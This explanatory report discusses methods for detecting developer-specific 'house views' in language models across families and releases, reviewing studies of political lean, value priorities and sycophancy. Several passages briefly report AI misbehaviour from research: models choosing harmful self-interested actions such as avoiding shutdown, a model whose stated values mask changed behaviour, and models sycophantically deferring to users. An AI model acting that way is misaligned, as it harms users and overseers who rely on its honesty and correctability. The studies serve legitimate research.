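# Measuring a Developer's House Views across Model Families and Checkpoints

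## What a developer's house view is and how a model could acquire one

Most developers of large language models release a line of them, in several sizes and with successors that follow within months. Models in one line often resemble each other in ways that have little to do with skill. They may change their answers equally often when a user disagrees, prioritize the same values in a dilemma, or give similar assessments of a politician. Such a tendency is the developer's house view if the developer's models share it, other developers' models show it less, and it results from choices the developer made. Calling it a "view" doesn't imply that the model believes anything, and a habit of style can qualify as well as an opinion.

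A tendency in a single model may be an accident of one training run, so a claim about the developer requires testing several of its models and comparing them with other developers' models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. Anyone who tested only Anthropic's six models would have seen the river in most answers and could have mistaken it for an Anthropic trait. But the other two companies' models also used it, and it appeared in 90.2% of the 2,150 answers that an earlier team had collected from 43 different models, so it is too common across the field to be one developer's house view. A better candidate is offering several metaphors in one answer, which Schaeffer and colleagues found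 in 132 answers, mostly from five of the 15 models. That would be worth pursuing if the five came from one company.

The same caution applies to political leanings. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open models whose sources do not overlap. In each of the large general collections, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. Across eight policy issues, the stance of the training text correlated with that of the models at 0.88. This correlation does not show that the text produced the models' stance, but if separate collections all lean left, a left lean in one company's models is weak evidence about that company in particular until someone has measured other companies' models.

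A distinctive tendency can also come from outside the developer, for instance if the developer trained its models on answers that another company's model wrote. A developer's own choices can also produce a tendency it never wanted, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors, and the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. OpenAI traced the habit to its own training. It compared its models only with one another, not with other developers' models, but it had a reason to think the habit did not come from a general internet trend. Users who had selected an optional "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, but those responses contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

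### What each stage of training can leave behind

Developers build a model in stages. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) defines a stage as any identifiable step that changes the model substantively, a definition it takes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores what developers disclose. Companies divide and name these stages differently. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) and *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) give unusually full accounts of them, because both groups publish their data and code along with their models.

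Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The developer starts with an untrained network and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. The developer decides which sources to include, which pages to filter out, and how much text to have other models write. The K2 Team generated about 10 trillion tokens of this synthetic text.

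Filtering or adding training text can change how a model behaves as well as what it knows. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was harmful but useful to an AI with goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI lowered the rate to 31%, and adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, about 1% of the data, lowered it to 9%. The added text also cut the rate from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents. All the models then received the same further training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful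 action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the added documents.

The next stage is mid-training, which usually means a shorter phase of the same next-token prediction on more specialised text, though *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. For Olmo 3, this stage covered 100 billion tokens, among which Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. The result is still a base model, meaning that it predicts text and has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. But its training text already contained a good deal of assistant-like behaviour, which a researcher who treats the model as a blank starting point will miss.

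Some developers also use this phase to introduce documents about the conduct they want. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how well the effect of such documents lasts through fine-tuning. They invented a trading world in which a model assigns ships to routes, and mid-trained the model on 190 million tokens about a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same decision. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, though, the model endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a survey of its stated values would have missed the change.

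Post-training is all the training that follows the base model. It typically starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or by the developer's earlier models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this at Anthropic. An existing Claude model drafts a situation in which a user faces an ethical dilemma, writes a reply, and then rewrites the reply to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution. The constitution is the document in which Anthropic describes the values and behaviour it wants. Anthropic also has Claude use the constitution to rank possible responses, and can train future versions on the results. An earlier model's habits can therefore pass to its successors without anyone choosing them again.

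The choice of fine-tuning examples affects the views a model expresses, even when the base model stays the same. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one Llama base model separately on two popular datasets and asked each version about immigration. One dataset made neutral answers more common, and the other made supportive ones more common.

In preference optimization, the training material is pairs of answers to one question, with a mark on the better answer. Hired workers often do the marking; Anthropic, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, mentions crowd workers who select preferences. The instructions and the taste of whoever marks the pairs can both leave a trace. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes this quantity for each pair:

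$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l)]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_w$ the better answer and $y_l$ the worse one. The model in training gives an answer probability $\pi_\theta$, and a fixed reference copy gives it probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so $g$ shows how far training has raised or lowered the answer's probability. The constant $\beta$ scales the comparison, and $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. If both answers take the same side on immigration, the pair does little to shift the model's position. Bhatia and colleagues found that the two answers in standard preference datasets usually express nearly the same values.

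In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a program that checks whether code runs, or a reward model, which is trained to score answers. The goblins came from a reward OpenAI had built to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but creature words rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that prompt. The company later found many of these words in the SFT data for GPT-5.5.

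After training, the developer can still change what users see through the system prompt, a text that the product places ahead of the user's message. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reported that OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 in its coding tool Codex to avoid goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction did not change the model's weights. Anyone who tested GPT-5.5 only through Codex would have measured the model and the instruction together. Safeguards can also change what users see. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, so a difference in what they refuse need not come from training.

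### Checkpoints, families, generations and forks

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. The K2 Team released 380 checkpoints for its six models. Anthropic calls checkpoints "snapshots" and tests several during training.

A model family consists of the models that one developer releases under one name, in several sizes and versions. They share some of their training, but rarely all of it. Four of the six K2-Horizon models were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, but according to the K2 Team, the training recipes differ most between sizes in post-training. Six models from such a family therefore provide more evidence than one model would, but less than six independently trained models would.

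A generation is a major version in a developer's line of models, as GPT-5 was after GPT-4.1. A point release, such as GPT-5.2, is a smaller update within a generation. Developers may retrain much more between generations than between point releases, though version numbers alone do not show how much.

Forks are models that start from the same base and go through different post-training. Ettinger and colleagues made three kinds from Olmo 3's base: one that writes out its reasoning, one that answers directly, and one that went straight to reinforcement learning. The base and the post-training can also come from different organizations. *Coopshift* (2026) lists 21 checkpoints, including Zephyr, which a Hugging Face team made from Mistral's base model, and Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute made from Meta's Llama. Identifying the right base takes care. InternLM2's developers released two pretrained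 versions, and only one is the documented starting point for the fine-tuned model. Some models have no released base to study, and Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B is one of them.

### Five claims of rising strength

Claims about a house view range from modest to ambitious:

1. The developer's released models differ on average from other developers' models.
2. The difference predicts how the developer's next model will behave.
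3. The difference arose in a particular stage of training.
4. A particular dataset, document or grader caused it.
5. The developer intended it.

To establish an average difference between developers, researchers need to ask the same questions of several models from each of several developers and measure how much each developer's models differ among themselves. Effect size (d) is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups. Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, warns that several hundred answers per developer may come from only three or four models, so that statistical tests treat repeated measurements of one model as independent evidence. Even a sound average difference doesn't identify its cause, which could be training text, architecture, post-training, product settings or some combination of them.

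Predictions about a developer's models must be tested on models that were not used to find the difference. Ideally, researchers write down what they expect before the next model appears, then check whether knowing the developer made the forecast more accurate than assuming the model would behave like other new models. Bosnjakovic does not claim to predict new models, and limits the inference to further questions of the same type. Even a tendency that has persisted for several releases can stop when the developer changes its training. OpenAI has removed the reward that favoured goblins, so their past rise is a poor guide to its later models.

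To find which training stage changed a model's stance, researchers give the same test to checkpoints from before and after a stage. Bhatia and colleagues measure the change as the probability of a stance at the later checkpoint minus its probability at the earlier one. A tendency that first appears in one stage may originate in an earlier one. In the shipping experiment, Baines and colleagues gave the same ambiguous fine-tuning examples to two models, one mid-trained on the charter and the other on profit. After fine-tuning, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. The shared fine-tuning could not explain this difference.

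A causal claim about one ingredient requires training with and without it while keeping everything else the same. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrites the example answers, the rate of harmful actions in their tests rose from about 1% to 19%. OpenAI has good evidence about the goblins, since it found a reward with the right bias and watched the habit spread during training, but it did not report training the same model again without that reward. GPT-5.5 could not serve as that test because its training had begun before the company found the cause.

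Testing a model cannot establish whether its developer intended the views it expresses. That requires evidence about the developer, such as internal records or a specification published before the model, and even a specification shows only what the developer wanted. Anthropic says that it publishes Claude's constitution partly so that people can tell intended behaviour from unintended, and warns that the model's behaviour in practice can differ from what it intended. In the goblin case, OpenAI wanted playful language and says that it "unknowingly" rewarded mentions of the creatures, so it identifies a probable cause but denies intending the result.

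## Comparing the values of released models from different developers

The simplest way to look for a house view is to ask released models from several developers the same questions and compare the answers. This requires no access to weights or training data, and researchers have used it to study traits as different as political sympathies and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, compared 19 models from 17 organizations in the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. They collected the answers in November and December 2024, so the models they tested are now about two years old or older.

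### How models describe political figures

Language models answer direct political questions inconsistently, and rewording the question or reordering the options can change the answer. Buyl and colleagues therefore measured models' opinions indirectly. They first asked a model for a description, with a prompt such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description, said that "someone" had written it, and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude rated its own description of Snowden as neutral. In pilot tests, models often refused when asked for a moral evaluation, but refused less often when the text was attributed to an unnamed writer.

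The names came from Pantheon, a database of historical figures drawn from Wikipedia. Of the 3,991 people selected, a little over half were politicians or military figures. Each model answered in every official United Nations language it supports (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian or Spanish). This produced 307,307 ratings. The researchers discarded refusals, descriptions that did not match the person's Wikipedia entry, and people whom too few models could describe, which left 257,417. The paper reports 77 combinations of model and language, but the languages it lists for each model add up to 68. The main results are the same as in the preprint, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024).

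To link ratings of individual people to ideologies, the researchers had GPT-4 read each person's English Wikipedia summary and assign tags from a list of 61, adapted from the Manifesto Project, which codes the platforms of political parties. Many tags come in pairs, such as support for the European Union and opposition to it. Nobody checked GPT-4's tags systematically. But the researchers sorted every model's ratings by the same tags, so tagging errors limit which patterns can appear but don't obviously favour one developer.

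The five answers became numbers from 0 to 1. If $s_{rp}$ is the score that respondent $r$ (one model in one language) gave to person $p$, and $P_t$ is the set of people with tag $t$, the respondent's average for that tag is

$$\mu_{rt} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} s_{rp}$$

The researchers then centred these averages by removing how highly each respondent rated people overall and how highly all respondents together rated each tag. A high value therefore means that the respondent rates people with this tag better than one would expect from those two overall levels.

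Each respondent has a profile of 61 numbers. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the profiles differ most, and then the direction that accounts for the most remaining variation. The first component explained 54.7% of the variance and ran from what Buyl and colleagues call progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. The second explained 11.3% and ran from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world order. Google's Gemini was far towards the progressive end of the first component, as was the German model Teuken when it answered in French or Spanish. Jais and Silma, two models built for Arabic speakers, were at the opposite end.

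### Separating language, region and developer

The same model gives different ratings in different languages, so some of this variation has nothing to do with developers. On the first component, answers in English, French and Spanish fell on the progressive side and answers in the other three languages on the conservative side. Chinese prompts produced better ratings for people who support the People's Republic of China and much worse ones for its critics. Russian prompts produced better ratings for supporters of Russia or the Soviet Union and for critics of the United States and the European Union. *It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon, 2026) also reports that the prompt's language amplifies geopolitical bias, but traces the bias itself to post-training.

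The averages by region do not fully remove the effect of language. The three Russian models answered only in Russian and English, so Russian prompts make up half of their average, compared with about an eighth for the American and European models. Some of the apparent difference between Russian and Western models must therefore come from the language of the prompts. Comparing the regions within a single language would avoid this.

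The study's most striking contrast varies both the developer's country and the language of the answers. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favorably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models gave better ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Buyl and colleagues present this as a combined effect, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a measure of what Chinese developers do to their models.

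Comparisons within one country and one language are more useful for identifying house views. Among American models answering in English, Gemini favoured people associated with inclusion, equality and sustainability, while xAI's Grok favoured people associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. Claude and GPT-4o resembled Grok, and Meta's two Llama models resembled Gemini. Among Chinese models answering in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen gave better ratings to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan gave better ratings to people associated with central planning. Buyl and colleagues suggest a plausible commercial explanation, which they did not test: Baidu serves the Chinese market, while Alibaba wants to do well on international leaderboards.

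Neither language nor nationality can explain these differences. But only Meta and Mistral contributed more than one model, so for the other 15 organizations we can't distinguish a trait of the company from a trait of the one model tested. For each tag, the significance tests compare the people who have it with the people who don't. This shows how reliably Gemini differs from the other models in the study, but not how another Google model would rate the same people. The researchers also chose the 19 models partly for their political diversity, and singled out Gemini and Grok because they were the furthest apart of the American models, so some spread was to be expected.

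### Does the evidence support the title?

The title refers to the creators' ideology, which the study did not measure. Buyl and colleagues judged whether each model's ratings fitted what one would expect given where its developer was based. They did not survey the companies' staff or analyse their policies. In an interview for Dolan (2026), *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, co-author Tijl De Bie said the models' viewpoints match "what are commonly perceived to be" their creators' views. He also said the effects may be relatively small in isolation. Teuken is an exception, because its developers had said they wanted it to reflect European values better than English-centred models do. Its position at the progressive end is consistent with that aim.

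A second difficulty is that each model graded its own writing. A high score can mean that the model wrote a flattering description, that it read a neutral one generously, or both. The researchers chose this method because a single grader would have introduced its own leanings into every score, and having all the models grade all the descriptions would have been very expensive. Centring removes a model's general severity, such as Teuken's tendency to answer "very negative", but it does not correct for how much of the scale a model uses. If two models rank everyone in the same order, the one that prefers extreme answers will look more ideological. Having several models regrade a sample of the descriptions would show how much the choice of grader affects the scores.

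Some of the models may also be built on foreign base models. The study lists Vikhr Nemo 12B as Russian and Silma 9B as Saudi, but doesn't report what either team started from. Vikhr Nemo's name and size suggest that it was built on Nemo, an open model from the French company Mistral. If so, the Russian average includes a model that got most of its training outside Russia, and any Russian leaning that Nemo lacks must have come from later training. The base model matters more for Silma because Silma's position is so extreme. If its developers started from an American model, its closeness to Jais would suggest that later training can move a model a long way. If they trained it from scratch on Arabic text, that text alone might explain the result.

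Buyl and colleagues say they did not aim to identify causes, since most of the companies disclose too little about how they build their models. They still infer that the regional differences reflect design choices as well as the text available in each language. These choices could include which documents to train on, and a company could select more Russian text to serve Russian users without trying to promote a Russian worldview. Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026) are more cautious in *Bias Similarity Measurement*, a study of social bias in 30 models. They treat comparisons between companies as observations only and avoid causal language for them.

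The study therefore supports the conclusion that, in late 2024, models from different regions and companies portrayed political figures differently, and that language accounted for only part of the difference. This conclusion is narrower than the one in the study's title.

### Which values models put first

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) studied how models handle ordinary requests in which two good aims conflict, which ratings of politicians reveal little about. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that earlier researchers had identified in real conversations with Claude. For each pair, a model wrote a user request that forced a trade-off, then two more versions in which the user leaned heavily towards one of the values. In one example, a user wants a paragraph telling the board that moving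 to the cloud will "definitely" halve IT costs, without caveats. After removing failed attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios, of which about 300,000 were distinct enough to draw different behaviour from models.

Twelve models answered: five Claude models, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Claude 4 Opus then scored the answers. For each scenario and each of its two values, it first wrote a scale of seven possible strategies, from extreme opposition to the value (0) to extreme support (6). It then matched every model's answer to the closest strategy. The researchers had found that asking directly for a number gave unreliable results. They defined disagreement on a scenario $x$ among a set of models $M$ as

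$$D(x, M) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{STD}\left(\{r_i^{v}\}_{i \in M}\right)$$

where $r_i^{v}$ is model $i$'s score for value $v$, and STD is the standard deviation. The formula takes whichever of the two values divides the models more. The researchers counted disagreement as high from 1.5 upwards. Two models reach that level if one scores 1 and the other 4, which means that one answer opposes the value and the other favours it.

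More than 220,000 scenarios produced significant disagreement between at least one pair of models. After the researchers removed near-duplicates, these numbers of high-disagreement scenarios remained:

| Models compared | Scenarios with high disagreement |
|---|---|
| All twelve | 43,960 |
| Five Claude models | 20,790 |
| Five OpenAI models | 26,295 |
| Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet | 9,245 |
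| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 10,160 |
| o3 and o4-mini | 21,953 |

Models from one developer thus disagreed in tens of thousands of cases, even within the same generation. The counts do not show whether models disagree more between developers than within them, because twelve models need a much broader split than two to reach a standard deviation of 1.5. A single outlier has less influence in a larger group.

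Some differences between models from the same developer have causes outside the models. Claude 4 Opus refused many more biology questions than Claude 4 Sonnet, including a harmless request for a study plan in synthetic biology. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to a separate safety filter that Anthropic ran alongside Opus.

To compare value priorities, the researchers had Claude 4 Opus name the values that set each model's answer apart from the others, then sorted these values into 26 categories. The developers did differ on some categories. Claude models more often expressed "ethical responsibility" and "intellectual integrity", while OpenAI's models more often expressed "efficiency and resource optimization" and "professional and technical excellence". Gemini stood out for "emotional depth". The paper is inconsistent about Grok, grouping it with OpenAI's models in one place and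 with Gemini in another. Other categories, including business effectiveness, personal growth, and social equity and justice, did not differ clearly by developer. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that developers pay less attention to these when they shape a model's character.

The results for Claude and OpenAI are better evidence of house views than anything in the study of political figures, because the pattern recurs across five models from each company. For Google and xAI there was only one model each, so nobody can tell the model's habits from the developer's. Buyl and colleagues, for example, placed Grok 1.5 towards the nationalist side of the American models, but Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris when an undecided voter demanded a one-sided recommendation. Because both the tests and the Grok versions differ, neither result can represent xAI as a whole.

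The study may make the separation between companies look cleaner than it is, for two reasons. First, to show that values are more similar within a company than between companies, the paper compares Claude 4 Opus with Claude 4 Sonnet, and GPT-4.1 with its mini version. Its example of a pair from different companies is Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two models most likely to give answers unlike the other models'. A more typical pair might have shown a smaller contrast. Second, a Claude model identified the values, using categories that came from conversations with Claude, so the scheme may be better at detecting values that Claude models tend to express. Several of the researchers also worked at Anthropic or in its fellows programme. Repeating the sorting with another company's model would be a simple check.

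### Published specifications as evidence of intention

A model specification is a document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave, so researchers can compare the models' behaviour with a stated aim. If a developer's models share a distinctive habit, and a specification published before their training calls for it, the developer probably intended it. If the specification calls for the opposite, the habit is probably a side effect. For many habits, the specification gives no clear guidance.

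Zhang and colleagues checked the five OpenAI models against the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. They gave three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the full document, a scenario and an answer, and used the majority verdict. In a random sample of 1,000 scenarios, all five models failed together in 1.1% of cases, with unclear verdicts counted as failures. Where the OpenAI models strongly disagreed, the rate was 5.1%. When such varied answers all fail, the researchers take it as a sign that the specification contradicts itself. For example, under one principle the model should assume that the user has good intentions, while others restrict risky information. For a borderline research question, there may be no answer that satisfies both.

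A habit that models share can conflict with a developer's stated aim. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. But under OpenAI's specification, models should present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion, and in a similar example involving a tobacco company, they should do the work without moralising. Someone who had tested only the models could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI wanted them to refuse. These passages suggest otherwise, although others stress factual accuracy and could justify refusing.

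In another case, a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence. All five models declined to explain how to make a firearm from household items, but some offered safer alternatives and others only refused. The judges accepted all the answers, so the specification has a gap here and cannot explain which style a model adopts.

The method depends on judges agreeing about what the document means, and they often disagreed. Each pair of judges gave the same verdict in about 68% to 77% of cases. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers as problematic, while o3 flagged 35.5%. In one case, a parent had asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the judges disagreed about whether leaving out two established theories breaks a rule about factual accuracy. Two human readers might well disagree about that too.

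GPT-4o first came out in May 2024, almost a year before the version of the specification that the researchers used. That version can be evidence of what OpenAI intended for GPT-4o only if the company later retrained the model or had already stated the same aims.

In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues described OpenAI's specification as the only detailed public one. Anthropic now publishes Claude's constitution too, so researchers can run a similar check on later Claude models. The constitution is weaker evidence about the five Claude models in the study, which were released before it was published. Their emphasis on ethical responsibility may have been deliberate, but the constitution cannot establish that.

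### A shared political lean, and differences within one company

Comparisons between developers can also hide what all the models have in common. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models three political questionnaires, ten times each. On the best known, the Political Compass, nearly all the models landed in the economically left-wing, socially libertarian quadrant, and none in either right-wing quadrant. The paper gives the share in the left-libertarian quadrant as 96.3%, which is not possible with 26 models, since 25 of 26 would be 96.2%.

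This is consistent with the wide spread that Buyl and colleagues found. They centred their data, which removed whatever the models had in common, so Grok's position on the nationalist side means only that it was further in that direction than the other models. Grok could still score left of centre on a political questionnaire. Because almost every model shares the left-wing lean, that lean cannot count as one company's house view.

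The models seem to share progressive cultural views more than a distrust of the state, which matters when labeling their shared lean. Across the 26 models, scores on the Political Compass's social axis were almost unrelated to authority scores on a second questionnaire, SapplyValues (a correlation of 0.05). They were much more closely related to SapplyValues scores for cultural progressivism (-0.64; the minus sign reflects the direction of the scales).

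Sakhawat and colleagues also found that model identity explained more than 90% of the variance on most axes. This shows that each model answers consistently when retested, but not that models from the same developer agree. Models available only through their developers' services scored higher on cultural progressivism than models with downloadable weights (4.54 versus 2.58). The reported p-value, below $10^{-25}$, is far too small for a t-statistic of 12.49 from a comparison of 26 models. It makes sense only if the analysis counted each model's repeated runs as independent observations, so the difference is less certain than it looks.

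How closely one company's models agree seems to depend on the company. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, on seven psychological questionnaires, each given five times in Chinese and five times in English. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly identical profiles and were the closest pair in the study. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini were fairly similar. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite clearly differed on several traits, including conscientiousness, emotional stability and willingness to accept harm for a greater good. Flash also gave no usable answer to 16.8% of questions after up to five attempts, compared with 1.9% for Flash-Lite. Testing only one of these two models would have given a misleading picture of Google.

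Google's models may still share other habits. Jeong and colleagues asked models questions about social groups, some of which could not be answered from the information given. They report that Google's open Gemma models favoured refusal and that its Gemini models also abstained heavily, while Meta's Llama 3.1 came close to neutrality with fewer refusals. Abstaining is a better candidate for a house view than the questionnaire scores because it appears in two of Google's product lines. But the researchers also found that instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant, mainly works by making models abstain, so some of the habit may be common to the whole field.

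The nine models in the psychometric study also had much in common. Most scored high on fairness and self-control, and low on dominance and willingness to harm. Shao and colleagues think similar training for helpfulness and safety may explain this. The profiles were still distinct enough for a classifier to identify the model correctly in about 84% of cases, compared with 11% by guessing. But the classifier was trained on data from the same models, so this result doesn't test for a house view. One way to do that would be to leave a model out and check whether its profile is closest to that of its developer's other model. The two Claude models would pass, since their profiles were the closest pair in the study, but the Gemini models might not.

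## Following one developer's models across generations

A comparison of current models can't show whether a difference between two companies will survive their next releases. To find out, researchers keep a set of questions fixed and put it to each new model from several developers. Every score then has a place in a grid, with developers along one side and generations along the other. One can write the score of developer $d$'s model in generation $g$ as

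$$y_{dg} = \mu + \alpha_d + \gamma_g + \delta_{dg}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all the scores. The term $\alpha_d$ is the distance between developer $d$'s models and that average in every generation, and a lasting house view requires it to be large. The term $\gamma_g$ is a shift that all developers' models share in generation $g$. The remainder, $\delta_{dg}$, belongs to one developer at one time. If it is large, developers change places between generations, and knowing who made a model is of little use for predicting its successor. Developers release models at different times and in different sizes, so the grid has many gaps, and researchers usually estimate these parts one at a time.

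Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, spent a median of three cents per model on tests that involve only conversation. Such tests are cheap, but keeping the comparison fair is harder because companies update models without notice and a public question can end up in the next release's training data. The software used to run a model can also affect its behavior. When a user insisted on something that a project's documentation contradicted, Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies in Google's own coding tool and in all six in a tool called OpenCode.

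Researchers can also lose access to old models. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 on the same scripted political conversations. Grok 4.3 still accommodated conservative users but no longer accommodated liberal ones. The comparison was possible only because the researcher had saved Grok 3's answers before the model became unavailable.

### Do developers keep the same order on different tests?

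Bosnjakovic tested 18 models from six developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI) on 18 behavioural dimensions between February and June 2026. Each question is a short passage with four blanks, each with five options. Only one blank measures the dimension, and its options run from 1 to 5 along a scale fixed in advance. The other three are decoys meant to make the question's purpose less obvious, although a comparison of versions with and without them found no effect on average scores.

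Not every dimension included all six developers, which left 230 pairwise comparisons between developers. A difference counted as meaningful if it was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons on that dimension and had an effect size of at least 0.2. Of the 230 comparisons, 79 met both criteria. On moral sycophancy, for example, Meta's models averaged 2.03 and Anthropic's averaged 1.48 (d = 0.59).

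The main result concerns the order of the developers. On 14 of the dimensions, one end of the scale is a defined failure, such as deferring to a user's authority or showing false balance (treating two sides as equal when the evidence favours one). Bosnjakovic ranked the five developers with data on all 14, giving rank 1 to the one whose models showed least of the failure, and used Kendall's W to measure how well the 14 rankings agreed. For $m$ rankings of $n$ developers,

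$$W = \frac{12 \sum_{i=1}^{n} (R_i - \bar{R})^2}{m^2 (n^3 - n)}$$

where $R_i$ is the sum of developer $i$'s ranks and $\bar{R}$ is the average of those sums. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every developer ends up with the same sum. Here the sums were 23 for Anthropic, 32 for OpenAI, 39 for Mistral, 53 for Google and 63 for Meta. Their average is 42, and the squared distances from it add up to 1,032, which gives W = 0.527.

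To test whether chance could produce this much agreement, one multiplies W by the number of rankings and by one less than the number of developers:

$$\chi^2 = m(n-1)W = 14 \times 4 \times 0.527 = 29.5$$

If each ranking were an independent random shuffle, a value this high would occur about six times in a million. Anthropic came first or second on 13 of the 14 dimensions, and Meta came last on 10.

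The other four dimensions measure leanings on questions that have no correct answer, such as how favourably a model writes about existing institutions. Three of them covered all five developers, and their rankings agreed no better than chance (W = 0.289, p = 0.48). Bosnjakovic concludes that developers differ consistently in how well their models avoid defined failures, but not in ideological lean.

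The second half of that conclusion is weak, because three rankings are too few to test it. For random rankings, W averages one divided by the number of rankings, which is 0.33 for three and 0.07 for 14. If the three rankings had agreed as well as the 14 did, the test would still have given p = 0.18. The result leaves open whether these developers have consistent political leanings.

### Could one common factor explain the order?

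The 14 dimensions overlap. False balance appears twice, once with its scale reversed, and five of the scales measure some form of sycophancy. A developer whose models flatter users less will score well on all five, so those scores are not independent evidence. Meta's last place depends heavily on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 2.23 on false balance, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B scored 1.34, better than every Claude model tested. Without the small model, Meta moves from fifth to third on false balance and emotional sycophancy, but stays last on moral sycophancy and two other scales.

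Bosnjakovic publishes all the ranks, which makes it possible to recalculate W without the overlapping scales and without Meta:

| Scales and developers included | W | p |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 scales, five developers | 0.53 | 0.000006 |
| Eight scales (no sycophancy, false balance once), five developers | 0.46 | 0.005 |
| All 14 scales, without Meta | 0.42 | 0.0005 |
| Eight scales, without Meta | 0.29 | 0.07 |

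Agreement remains clear with either change alone. With both, the evidence for a common order among the remaining four developers is only suggestive. The ranks also don't show how small some gaps are. On one of the eight scales, which measures giving up the truth to calm a conflict, the five developers' averages ranged only from 2.22 to 2.29, but that scale's ranking counts as much as any other.

A deeper problem is that the same models produced all 14 rankings. If a weak model does badly on most scales, any group that contains it, even a random one, will tend to rank low on most scales. The p-value therefore rules out independent random rankings but not random groups of models. A better test would shuffle the developers' names among the 18 models many times and recalculate W after each shuffle.

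General capability is an obvious candidate for this common factor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between 17 capability benchmarks, so models that do well on one usually do well on the others. The models Bosnjakovic tested also differed in how advanced they were. Anthropic's included its flagship Claude Opus 4.6, while Google's were mostly from its cheaper Flash line.

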